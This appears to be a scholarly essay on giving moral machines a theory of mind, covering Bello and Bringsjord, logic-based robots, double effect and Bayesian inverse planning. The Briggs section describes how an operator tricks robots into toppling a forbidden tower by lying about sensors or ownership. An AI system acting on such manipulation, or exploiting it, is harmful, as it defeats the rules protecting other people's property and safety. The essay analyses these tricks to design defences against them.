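A result that Hiatt and Trafton discuss would be a useful test of Bello and colleagues' model. In a 2005 study by Leslie and colleagues, Sally wants to put some fish under a box that has no kitten under it, but the kitten moved from one box to the other while she was out of the room. Children have to predict that she will choose the box where the kitten now is. Of 16 children, aged about four and three-quarters, who had passed an ordinary false-belief task, only 25% answered correctly. When the experimenter asked where Sally would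 *first* try to put the fish, 71% did. In the model, a child who passes the ordinary task has already learned to refocus, and Sally's world already has the kitten in the wrong place. The child needs only a short further inference to reach the right answer, and nothing in the model suggests it should be so hard. Hiatt and Trafton explain the difficulty by a separate ability to run simulations, which they think develops later.

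Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about general resources without using Polyscheme. Christensen and Michael argue that even infants' representations of belief depend on executive functions and on general knowledge stored in memory. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built a model of mindreading from a general theory of how people make decisions from experience. These proposals rely on different mechanisms, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others, but they make it less likely that the Sue model's success depends on some peculiarity of its architecture.

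None of these stories contains a moral question, although Bello and Bringsjord later proposed to build moral judgement on such mindreading machinery. To excuse Grace for the poisoned coffee, the program would need a world in which the powder is sugar. The architecture could easily supply one, since it already reasons about identity and category. But Grace and the program could both see the powder, so comparing their lines of sight would reveal no difference. The program would also have to know that people usually believe labels.

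## Bello and Bringsjord's proposal for a moral machine

A program given the rule that people usually believe labels could infer what Grace thought she was putting in the coffee, but it would still need a way to get from her belief to a moral judgement. Bello and Bringsjord took up that problem in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013). They asked researchers in machine ethics, who try to make machines behave ethically, to make their theories fit the experimental findings on human moral judgement.

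Bello and Bringsjord begin by noting that, to make moral judgements, a machine needs some idea of free will, of what a person is, and of who can do wrong or be wronged. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these, and Bello and Bringsjord don't expect them to agree on one, so an engineer has no settled theory to program.

A machine also has to give explanations that the people it works with can understand. Bello and Bringsjord don't expect anyone to build a machine that does this and also always does the right thing according to some general ethical theory. A machine that ranked acts purely by the harm they do would rank Grace's accident as worse than her failed poisoning. The ranking would be consistent, but Grace's colleagues would want to know why it ignored her intentions.

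Bello and Bringsjord tentatively propose studying folk concepts, the everyday ideas of freedom, personhood and responsibility that people use without a theory. They want to learn how these concepts depend on the architecture of the human mind, including its capacity for mindreading. They contrast this approach with rational-actor models, in which agents reason perfectly towards their goals. They say much of philosophical ethics assumes such models.

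Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, add that people have built an elaborate system of moral practices without settling whether free will is compatible with determinism. They cite research by Andrew Monroe and colleagues, who found that a choice seems freer to ordinary people if it fits the person's desires, if she made it intentionally and if nothing constrained her. A machine could check for these features without taking a position on metaphysics, but it would need mindreading to check for the first two because they concern the person's mental states.

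This is a good argument for giving mindreading to machines that have to justify themselves to people. It is weaker as an argument that moral judgement requires mindreading, because it barely applies to a machine that never has to explain its verdicts. It also assumes that ordinary people agree with one another more than philosophers do.

### Intuitions about the self

Bello and Bringsjord tried out their approach on a case study of people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They suggest that much of the variation in these intuitions between people comes from how mindreading interacts with the way people organise their knowledge into concepts.

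Intuitions about responsibility can vary a great deal with the wording of a question. In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols describe an experiment about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. Some participants were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and only 14% said yes. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible, which can't be true if nobody in Universe A can be.

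Knobe and Nichols trace the reluctance to hold people in Universe A responsible to ideas about the self. If John's brain states determine what he does, people may feel that his brain, rather than John, is making the decisions. This presumably depends on what they think John is. They can count his brain's decisions as his own if they think of him as a body, brain included, but may not if they think of him as a separate executor who has thoughts and feelings without being identical to them.

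Bello and Bringsjord modelled their case by adding constraints based on psychological distance to the 2007 program that worked out where Sue thought the cookie was. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. For example, people might think of a holiday next year as a chance to rest, but think about packing a suitcase and catching an early taxi if the holiday is tomorrow.

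The 2007 program carried its own beliefs into everyone's imagined world in the same way, whether the person was a close friend or a stranger. Distance is a reason to treat them differently. A program might fill a friend's world with particular facts and a stranger's with generalities, such as that people avoid pain. In Universe A, it might represent Bill as a man who planned a fire, but "a person" as one link in a chain of causes. It would then condemn Bill and excuse people in general, as the participants did.

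However, Bill lives in the same imaginary universe as everyone else described in the experiment, so he is no closer to the participants in time or likelihood. The difference would have to come from his being a particular individual. He also commits a horrifying crime, and the participants' emotions alone may explain their answers. Bello and Bringsjord describe their results as initial ones, which suggest that studying folk concepts can improve theories of cognitive architecture and make the data easier to interpret. Such improvements would help explain human judgements, but they wouldn't show that a machine with the same architecture judges well.

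### What a computational theory has to contain

In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) list three minimal requirements for an artificial helper that reads minds. It must infer people's beliefs from what it observes, use those beliefs to predict behaviour, and handle beliefs about beliefs. A machine that judges people needs more. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, Bello presents a diagram of blame supplied by Bertram Malle that also includes desires, intentions, obligations, negligence and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Combining these lists with the evidence on human mindreading gives eight requirements.

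The machine has to keep the beliefs it attributes to others separate from its own. False-belief tasks test this ability, but the separation also matters when the machine acts. In Bello's 2011 model, an onlooker's false belief could trigger the program's action. A hospital robot that worked the same way might give a patient a drug because a confused visitor thought the patient needed it.

A moral machine also needs a default assumption about the many beliefs of other people for which it has no evidence, and a way to override that default. When the override fails, the defaults that Leslie and Bello use can lead the machine to judge that someone who acted in ignorance did wrong knowingly. A machine that assumed ignorance instead would accept too many excuses.

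A third requirement is a set of links from perception to belief, and from belief and desire to action. In the logic that Bello, Licato and Bringsjord use for their robots, agents know whatever they perceive and believe whatever they know. An agent who intends to do something does it, unless she is busy doing something else. For simplicity, every agent also perceives everything that happens. Under this assumption, Maxi would see his mother move the chocolate, so a machine that judges real people needs a much fuller account of what they could see and what they noticed.

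Bello, Licato and Bringsjord call nested mental states, such as beliefs about beliefs, an "absolute requirement". To recognise a lie, for instance, a machine has to attribute to the speaker an intention about what the listener will believe. They say the same of beliefs about oneself, which they illustrate with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess. Then he realises that he is that shopper. His belief about the shopper was true all along, but it couldn't lead him to stop until he knew it was about himself. A machine that confused believing "the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess" with believing "I am making a mess" would blame him for knowingly spilling the sugar.

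People can also be wrong about their own beliefs. Bello borrows the example of Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but never sees her black students as bright. He asks what she believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a black student should trust her.

The reasons for including obligations come from research on blame and from the practical needs of robots. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* quotes a warning by Bringsjord and colleagues that some people will fail to meet their obligations, and that robots must be able to cope when they do. But the 2015 logic has a rule that makes such failures hard to represent. If an agent has an obligation, believes she has it, and believes the conditions for it hold, she intends to fulfil it. The rule may be sensible for a robot, but people often know what they ought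 to do and don't intend to do it.

The machine must be able to reason about counterfactuals, which are situations that differ from what happened. To decide whether someone caused a harm, it has to consider whether the harm would have happened without her. To decide whether she was negligent, it has to consider whether reasonable care would have prevented it.

Finally, it needs a realistic account of the limits of human attention and memory. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord criticise theories that treat a person's beliefs as a complete and consistent set. Yet their own logic sets no limit on how many conclusions a person draws from her beliefs. If she believes P, and believes that P implies Q, the logic allows the conclusion that she also believes Q. Suppose a host knows that the cake contains nuts and that nuts make her guest ill, but in the rush of serving she hands him a slice without connecting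 the two facts. By this rule, she believed the cake would make him ill, which makes her forgetfulness look like malice.

PsychSim, the simulation platform that Gurney and colleagues use, simplifies its models of other agents, mainly by leaving out things that make little difference to the agent doing the modelling. This saves computation, but a robot may leave out things that matter a great deal to the person it is judging. A realistic model of people should also limit how many layers of belief they can handle. Recent evidence cited by Apperly and colleagues suggests that earlier research greatly overestimated that number.

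### How a mindreader settles on one thought

The remaining requirement is a way to select the relevant thought. Apperly and colleagues argue that every existing theory leaves this out. Someone can have the concepts of belief and desire and know the rules that connect them, but still be unable to say what a friend is thinking.

One difficulty is that any behaviour fits many beliefs. When Maxi goes to the cupboard, he may believe that his chocolate is there, or that it is there every day except Thursday. More observations would rule out some of these beliefs but would never leave only one. Another difficulty is that people are inconsistent. If Maxi prefers chocolate to crisps, crisps to nuts and nuts to chocolate, we can't work out by logic alone which preference is the mistake.

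Existing theories don't remove these difficulties. Leslie, for example, doesn't explain how his mechanism produces candidate beliefs or how the selection processor determines which one to suppress. Simulation theory still has to explain how people know which facts about the other person's situation are relevant.

Apperly and colleagues propose that mindreaders proceed in three steps. First, they use rules to exclude some thoughts. Anna Karenina, for instance, can't have an opinion about smartphones. Then a few plausible candidates come to mind, shaped by years of talking and doing things with other people. Finally, the mindreader chooses the one that seems most appropriate in the circumstances.

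Bello and Bringsjord compare this to choosing a present. Bruno has to organise a birthday gift for Tulip, the head of his department. He thinks she would enjoy a wine-tasting class most, but some of her colleagues don't drink, and it might be awkward to draw attention to her liking for alcohol. The staff give her opera tickets instead. Bruno has to consider both what Tulip wants and what everyone else will think of the choice.

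On this account, an attribution of a thought is good if a group of people, usually including the person whose thought it is, would accept it given enough time to discuss it. Some evidence comes from a test by Lee and colleagues, in which 2,612 adolescents and adults interpreted stories about social situations. The stories' writers decided which answers were correct. Participants did better when they resembled a story's writer, although the best mindreaders were least affected by this. A designer who relies on her own sense of what is plausible may therefore build a machine that is better at reading people who resemble her than at reading others.

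Agreement is a risky standard for blame, however. Everyone on a hospital ward might agree that an unpopular nurse hadn't bothered to read a label, when she had read it but misunderstood it. Apperly and colleagues say their account concerns how people mindread in practice, and leaves open what makes an attribution true. But the nurse could lose her job over a false one, so a machine that judges her should look for evidence that could show that the group is wrong.

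They also leave open how a machine could carry out the three steps. They raise the possibility that deep neural networks could generate plausible candidates and formal methods could select among them.

### A case of negligence

Suppose a technician called Omar puts vials of the strong version of a drug in the drawer for the weak version, because the supplier's new boxes for the two look alike. Ruth, a nurse, takes a vial without reading the label, as she has done for years, and injects a patient, who becomes seriously ill. The label is accurate, and the hospital requires nurses to read it. Ruth is at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and an alarm is sounding nearby. The hospital later asks a machine with access to its stock records and cameras whether Ruth was to blame.

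Each requirement affects the answer, as we can see by leaving them out one at a time.

| Missing part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Separation of its own beliefs from Ruth's | The machine concludes that Ruth knew the vial held the strong drug |
| A default for unobserved beliefs | It can't assume that Ruth knew overdoses are dangerous |
| Selection of the relevant thought | It can't choose among the many beliefs that fit what she did |
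| Links from perception to belief and action | It can't tell how reading the label would have affected her |
| Nested attribution | It misses that Omar relied on Ruth to check, and she relied on him |
| Obligations | It finds an innocent mistake and no fault |
| Counterfactuals | It would treat a misprinted label no differently |
| Human limits | It takes her lapse of attention for a deliberate choice |

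The counterfactual question also requires mindreading. Ruth's fault was that she didn't check the label, and the machine can establish this from the camera without inferring her thoughts. But to find out whether checking would have protected the patient, it has to work out what she would have thought and done if she had read the label. She would have believed that the vial held the strong drug, and because she wanted to help the patient, she would have put it back. If the manufacturer had printed the wrong label, she would have injected the drug anyway.

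The eight requirements don't determine how much to blame Ruth. A machine that met them all could report that she broke a rule, meant no harm, was exhausted and could have prevented the injury. It would still have to determine how much care to expect from a nurse after twelve hours, and how much of the responsibility belongs to Omar or to whoever planned the shifts. Bello and Bringsjord look to human judgements for guidance on such questions.

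### Whether to copy human moral psychology

The obvious objection is that human judgements are often bad. It seems perverse to build in political bias, or the harshness people show when distracted, when a machine could be free of these faults.

Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, thinks human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of how self-interested organisms can cooperate. He thinks engineers should work on that problem directly, learning what they can from psychology without simulating it. He draws on John Rawls's moral theory to defend the Maximin principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, warns that machines that learned from human behaviour would reproduce and magnify our moral failures.

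Folk concepts may also contain mistakes. In *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, Cossara (2012) replies to Knobe and Nichols that some of the worry about responsibility in a mind that works like a computer does come from confusion. If he is right, a machine that reproduced the intuition would reproduce the confusion too.

Bello and Bringsjord can answer Leben that many philosophers reject Rawls's theory, so he doesn't avoid the disagreement Bello and Bringsjord started from by choosing it. They can also argue that people should be able to understand the machine's reasons. If Ruth's colleagues can't follow those reasons, they can't tell when the machine has made a mistake, and they may not know what to do differently next time. Bello makes the related complaint that the military systems of his day put regulations and the laws of war into formal rules but had nothing like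 common sense. He was thinking of robots for disaster relief and medicine as well as weapons.

However, a machine could be intelligible to people without judging as they do. It could use a model of human moral psychology to predict and talk to people, and a different standard to reach its verdicts. A doctor can understand why a patient is afraid of a safe vaccine without sharing the fear. But if the machine reached its verdict on Ruth by the Maximin principle and then attributed it to her carelessness, the explanation would be false. Her colleagues would expect the machine to treat other careless nurses the same way, and it might not.

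The best case for Bello and Bringsjord's proposal is therefore that a machine should actually use concepts such as intention, mistake and negligence when it judges. It doesn't have to copy everything people do with those concepts. For example, it can judge whether Ruth was careless without blaming her more because she belongs to an unpopular group. This is compatible with much of what Leben says, since he too wants engineers to learn from moral psychology.

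But it isn't always clear which human tendencies are faults. Most people punish a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who hits a tree, and even after careful thought they may see this as justice. Others, like many of the Yasawans, give much less weight than Americans do to whether a harm was an innocent mistake. A machine whose explanations satisfied Americans might baffle these Yasawans, and vice versa. A designer can learn from experiments how people judge these cases, but she still has to decide which judgements the machine should follow, and that is a moral question of the kind philosophers disagree about.

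## Robots that reason in logic about belief, intention and duty

Gordon Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that a machine can perfectly apply the moral rules its designer chose and still do wrong if it has the facts wrong. Other researchers were building systems that solve a moral problem once somebody has described it, for instance by stating that a soldier is surrendering. A working robot has to get that description from its own sensors and from people, who sometimes lie.

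Briggs uses a deliberately trivial morality to illustrate the difficulty. A room contains towers of soda cans in different colours, and the robot's only rule is never to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants the red tower destroyed, but it belongs to somebody who is away.

The first robot, M1, refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it into position and tells it to go straight, and M1 knocks the tower down, because nobody gave it the rule that driving into a tower destroys it. A programmer can add that rule, but next time the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple onto it. A robot that checked for every possible trick might never get anything done. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the relevant consequences of an action without checking all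 the irrelevant ones.

The later robots understand driving but fail because of how they treat what the operator tells them. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", believes everything he says, so it drives ahead when he tells it that its sensor is broken and the tower is really green. GI-2 trusts its sensors over his word, so he tells it that the owner has given him the red tower, a claim no sensor can check. GI/PS-1, which is also a "paranoid skeptic", stops believing the operator once he has ordered something unethical. This defeats him, but the robot also stops believing an honest user who has mixed up the towers, so she can't explain her mistake.

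The robot therefore has to distinguish a malicious order from a mistaken one. Briggs says it would have to establish whether the operator knows the rule, realises the order will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. The robot could ask. If it points out that going straight will knock down the red tower, an honest operator will apologise and withdraw the order. Briggs admits that it is hard to judge people's trustworthiness from their own answers, and he doesn't claim to have a full solution.

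If GI-2 demanded written proof of ownership, the operator's story about the gift would fail whatever the robot thought of him, so one could argue that it needs better security rather than mindreading. But like the cloakroom machine that returns coats by ticket number, it would then treat a confused owner who had lost her papers the same way as a thief.

More recent work on robots that refuse orders still faces this problem. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples such as a robot guide dog that won't obey "go" when it isn't safe, and a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient is in distress. It also recommends a chain of command through which users can override the robot's objection. An override would protect the honest user from GI/PS-1, but it would help the malicious operator just as much. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark of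 robot refusals, includes two simple policies for comparison. One obeys every command, and the other refuses whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold. Neither policy depends on what the person giving the order knows or wants.

### A formal language for mental states

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (2006) that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a logic of obligation that people have chosen. If permissibility depends on what somebody knows and wants, that logic has to represent mental states as well as duties. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute use such a logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core records which states of the world hold at which times and which events begin or end them.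 It adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends, says and ought to do. Each operator specifies the agent and the time.

In this notation, two facts about the soda cans might look like this:

`O(robot, t, σ, ¬happens(action(robot, topple), t))`

`B(robot, t, B(operator, t, Holds(green(tower), t)))`

The first means that if the robot is in situation σ at time t, it ought not to topple the tower. The second is nested and means that the robot believes that the operator believes that the tower is green. It can be true even if the robot knows that the tower is red.

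Under one of the calculus's inference rules, when a speaker tells a hearer something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. This avoids GI-1's mistake, since the robot doesn't have to believe it too. But the rule treats every speaker as sincere, so a robot that followed it would conclude that the operator thinks the red tower is his, and would excuse him. It would need further rules to suspect a lie.

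Ordinary logic can't safely handle statements about what someone knows or intends. Suppose a detective knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that. A program that treats "knows" like any other relation may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The same kind of replacement would lead it to conclude wrongly that Grace intends to poison the coffee, because she intends to put the powder in it and the powder is the poison.

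The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each statement about a mental state with a single meaningless symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can be swapped (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*). It then gives the result to an ordinary prover. If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies its rules about belief and obligation, works out what follows within each agent's beliefs, adds the new conclusions and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or has nothing more to add.

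ShadowProver can pass the Maxi test and much harder ones. *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* reports simulations of false-belief tasks with any number of layers of belief, such as what Maxi thinks his mother thinks he thinks. A robot probably has little use for most of these layers, since Stenseke (2025) finds in *How to build nice robots* that reasoning about beliefs about beliefs brings no significant strategic advantage beyond the second level.

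The calculus can also represent conflicting duties. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab describes a simulated robot that is obliged to give health packs to injured soldiers but has only one pack when it meets two of them. The robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

### The doctrine of double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used the calculus to program an old principle about actions that do both good and harm. In their test cases, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second there is no switch, but the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. The doctrine permits switching and forbids pushing, and most people's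 answers in experiments follow it. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite a study by Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human, so a robot that acts as a person should may not satisfy everyone.)

An action has to meet all the conditions in the table.

| Condition | What the program needs to know about the agent's mind |
|---|---|
| No rule forbids the action | Nothing |
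| It does more good than harm, by more than a set margin | Nothing |
| The agent intends the good effects | Intentions |
| The agent does not intend the bad effects | Intentions |
| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Nothing, given how the program defines a means |
| The agent would rather not have to act at all | A preference, but the program leaves this condition out |

The last condition requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which is hard to automate. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) builds on the same calculus to address this kind of reasoning.

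To check the second condition, the program simulates what happens with and without the action. Each death counts as −1, and the required margin is 0.5. Both switching and pushing leave one person dead instead of two, a gain of 1, so both pass.

The program then determines whether the harm is a means. It deletes every statement in its description of the world that mentions anything involved in the harm, and checks whether the good effect still follows. In the switching case, it removes the man on the side track. The trolley still turns onto that track and the other two people survive, so his death is a side effect. In the pushing case, removing the man who is pushed leaves nothing to stop the trolley. The two people die, so the program classifies his death as a means and rejects the action.

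| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Statements describing the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking for prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together.

This deletion test checks whether the victim was needed, which can differ from whether the harm was needed. Suppose the switch is faulty and electrocutes the signalwoman who throws it on the agent's orders. Her death saves no one, but if the program deletes every statement about her, nobody throws the switch, so the program classifies her death as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a similar example, in which someone hits a window with a bat, and call their definition a first attempt.

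The intentions also contribute strikingly little. The paper presents the doctrine as treating intentions as crucial, yet switching and pushing both pass the two conditions about intentions. Only the deletion test separates them, and it doesn't refer to anybody's mind. In both cases the simulated agent intends only to save two people, although someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley presumably intends at least that it should hit him.

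The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect shows why this is a weakness. It sometimes permits an agent to benefit from a harm that serves as a means, as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm. To implement it, a programmer would have to drop the deletion test and rely on the conditions about intentions, and the program would then approve of pushing.

Intentions do make a difference in another of their examples. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. The doctrine permits the first car's action but not the second's, even though the two would look the same to an onlooker.

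### Judging someone who is mistaken

The 2017 conditions suit a robot checking its own plans better than one judging somebody else. If a judge who knows that the powder is poison applies them to Grace's accident, the harm far outweighs the good, and the action fails whatever Grace believed. Govindarajulu and colleagues fixed this in their 2019 version, which requires the agent to *believe* that the action is not forbidden and that it will do enough good. They also let an agent use harm as a means if it knows that the harm will affect only itself, so the doctrine no longer forbids self-sacrifice.

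Failed attempts are harder for the program to judge. The 2017 formalisation tests for bad intentions by checking whether the agent intended any of the harmful effects the action actually has. When Grace tries to poison her co-worker with what turns out to be sugar, there are no harmful effects to check, so the program rejects her action only because she intends nothing good. If she also wanted the coffee to taste nice, her action could pass. To reject it in that case, the program would have to consider the effects she expected as well as those that occurred.

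### Where the mental states come from

In the trolley simulations, the programmers specified that the agent ought to save the two people and believes this. The program then derived the agent's intention using the rule that agents intend to do what they believe they must. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to work out the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell participants whom to save. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) formalises how actions such as promising create obligations, in a related logic called the situation calculus. A program could use such rules to work out some duties from a record of events, but it would still need another source for people's intentions.

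To apply their check to robots that other people have built, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need access to at least the robot's intentions and prohibitions. They argue that one can't always work out intentions from what a system values. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few intend to, because they don't expect to succeed. A planning program with an explicit goal is easy to check, since the goal can serve as the intention. If only a system's inputs and outputs are available, the check is impossible. One could ask such a system what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer. This is the same problem Briggs raised, except that the robot must be trusted instead of the operator.

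Robots controlled by language models make this more pressing. *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence and unlawful actions* (Culverhouse, 2025) reports on a journal article about their dangers. A language model could perhaps translate a scene into formulas for a prover, but if it misdescribed what somebody believed, even a flawless proof would not make the conclusion reliable. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models generally follow valid patterns of reasoning about norms and knowledge, but with notable inconsistencies and some human-like biases.

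A machine that has to judge people needs a way to infer their beliefs. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes a formal method for doing this from a record of the information each agent has been exposed to. The method distinguishes having a false belief from having no belief. A guest who misread the label in a coat has a false belief about whose it is, while one who never learned that there was a second, similar coat has no belief about that second coat. The distinction matters for blame, because only the first guest looked at the label. The machine can still go wrong, because it has to reconstruct the other person's record from what it has observed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) avoids beliefs and other states of mind, and assesses an agent's intention by comparing its behaviour with a model of what it knows. Other researchers infer intentions using probability.

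### Perfect reasoners and missing proofs

The calculus assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which logicians call logical omniscience. The same assumption made the forgetful host look malicious. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that normal humans are not like this, but think the assumption fits organisations and other deliberate agents better. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the remedy as a balance between making agents less idealised and leaving them enough logical ability. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related idealisation, that getting evidence takes no resources. Its logics represent what an agent can find out with a given amount of time, memory or energy. Something like this would help in judging Ruth, the nurse who didn't read the label, since reading it would have taken her very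 little effort.

Two other rules cause trouble for moral judgement in particular. One carries every belief forward in time, so, taken literally, nobody forgets anything or changes her mind. If Ruth believed at noon that a vial was weak and discovered at one o'clock that it was strong, she would then believe both, and from that contradiction she could infer anything. Under the other rule, agents do what they intend to do. *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) acknowledges that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. The thief who takes her own coat by mistake is such an agent.

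The great advantage of this approach is that people can inspect the reasoning. Someone who disagrees with the verdict on pushing can go through the proof line by line and find the premise she rejects. As of 2019, the group had not proved that ShadowProver's method never derives a false conclusion from true premises, or that it finds every proof there is. The first gap is not very serious, because people can check each proof separately. The second is worse, because the program treats an agent as having no bad intention whenever it fails to prove that the agent has one. If the prover misses a proof, or a programmer forgets to write down a motive, the program can clear a guilty agent. Better engineering cannot entirely remove this risk, because no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows from others in a logic this expressive.

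The amount of computation is a related worry. The two trolley cases used fewer than 40 statements each and took a little over four seconds of computing in total, but a hospital robot would need vastly more statements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems, but are cautiously optimistic because people who verify software with logic manage despite the same difficulty. Stenseke argues that moral decisions involving planning, causal inference or logic generally require an unrealistic amount of computation unless something narrows the problem. He recommends designing each machine for a particular human practice, which limits the situations it can meet and the actions open to it. A robot that only hands out drugs on a ward would need to know about drugs, patients and staff, and little else. That should make the proofs shorter, but it may not make the robot much harder to fool.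 Briggs's robots had just one rule to follow in a room full of cans, and the operator still kept finding tricks that their designers had not foreseen.

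## Inferring intentions by probability and judging what is permissible

When the operator orders Briggs's robot to knock down the red tower of cans, the robot can't prove whether he is malicious or has mixed up the towers. But it could use a method called inverse planning to estimate how likely each explanation is, given what he does. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed the method as an account of how people understand one another, and engineers have since built it into machines.

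Planning goes from a state of mind to an action. Someone who wants coffee and believes it is in the kitchen will probably go to the kitchen. Inverse planning runs the other way. The observer considers several states of mind the person might be in, works out how likely each one makes the action, and shifts her confidence towards those that make it likely. Bayes' rule determines the size of the shift:

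`P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a)`

Here m is a possible state of mind and a is the action. P(m) is the prior, the probability of m before the observer sees the action. P(a | m) is the likelihood, the probability that someone in that state of mind would act this way. P(m | a) is the posterior, the probability of m after the observer sees the action. P(a) is the sum of P(a | m) × P(m) over all the states of mind under consideration. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

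The likelihood rests on the assumption that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. An action's expected utility is the value of its possible results to the agent, weighted by how probable she thinks they are, minus the effort it takes. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is 2.5, she is about 12 times as likely to choose an action as one whose expected utility is one unit lower.

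### Two jars

Suppose Nadia is making coffee for a colleague in a laboratory kitchen. She walks past a jar labelled "sugar", takes an unlabelled jar from a shelf, and spoons white powder from it into his cup. An observer considers whether she wants to sweeten the coffee or poison her colleague. The observer starts with a 1% probability of poisoning, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers easy to read. A poisoner would take the unlabelled jar 80% of the time, and someone who wanted sugar would take it only 2% of the time.

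| | Nadia wants to poison him | Nadia wants to sweeten the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood of passing the sugar and taking the other jar | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0080 | 0.0198 |
| Posterior | 29% | 71% |

The observer then notices that the sugar jar is made of glass and is empty. Someone who wanted to sweeten the coffee would now have a good reason to try another jar, so that likelihood rises from 2% to, say, 50%. The probability of a harmful intention falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.495), or 1.6%, barely above where it began.

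The empty jar clears Nadia only because she could see that it was empty. If the jar were opaque china and she had never lifted the lid, she would have had the same reason to use it as before, and the probability should stay at 29%. If the observer thinks Nadia was equally likely to know or not know that it was empty, the probability is 3%. So the observer has to infer what Nadia believes in order to infer what she intends.

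The prior also matters a great deal. An observer who started with a 10% probability of poisoning would reach 82% after seeing Nadia take the unlabelled jar, but only 15% after seeing the empty one. Two people can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and disagree about whether she is dangerous. This may partly explain why Yasawans, who may suspect hidden motives behind harmful acts, rated accidents as partly deliberate.

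### The food trucks

In the poisoned coffee stories, the text states what Grace believes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, asked people to infer a character's beliefs from movement alone. Their animations show a student, drawn as a triangle, who leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots. He can see the near one from his door, but a building hides the far one.

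In one animation, the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They infer a desire for something that never appears in the scene and a false belief about where it is.

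To make such inferences, the model needs a more detailed version of Bayes' rule:

`P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)`

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The rightmost term is the observer's prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. Moving left, the next term gives what the student would see, V, from where he stands, and the one after that gives his new beliefs B₁ once he has seen it. The last term gives the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would take action A. The full model repeats this for every step of the student's walk.

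In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. The researchers analysed 73 animations and compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three rival models. The first rival assumes that the student always knows where every truck is, much as a three-year-old expects Maxi to know where the chocolate is. The second assumes that walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out mental states and relies on cues such as whether he is moving towards a truck.

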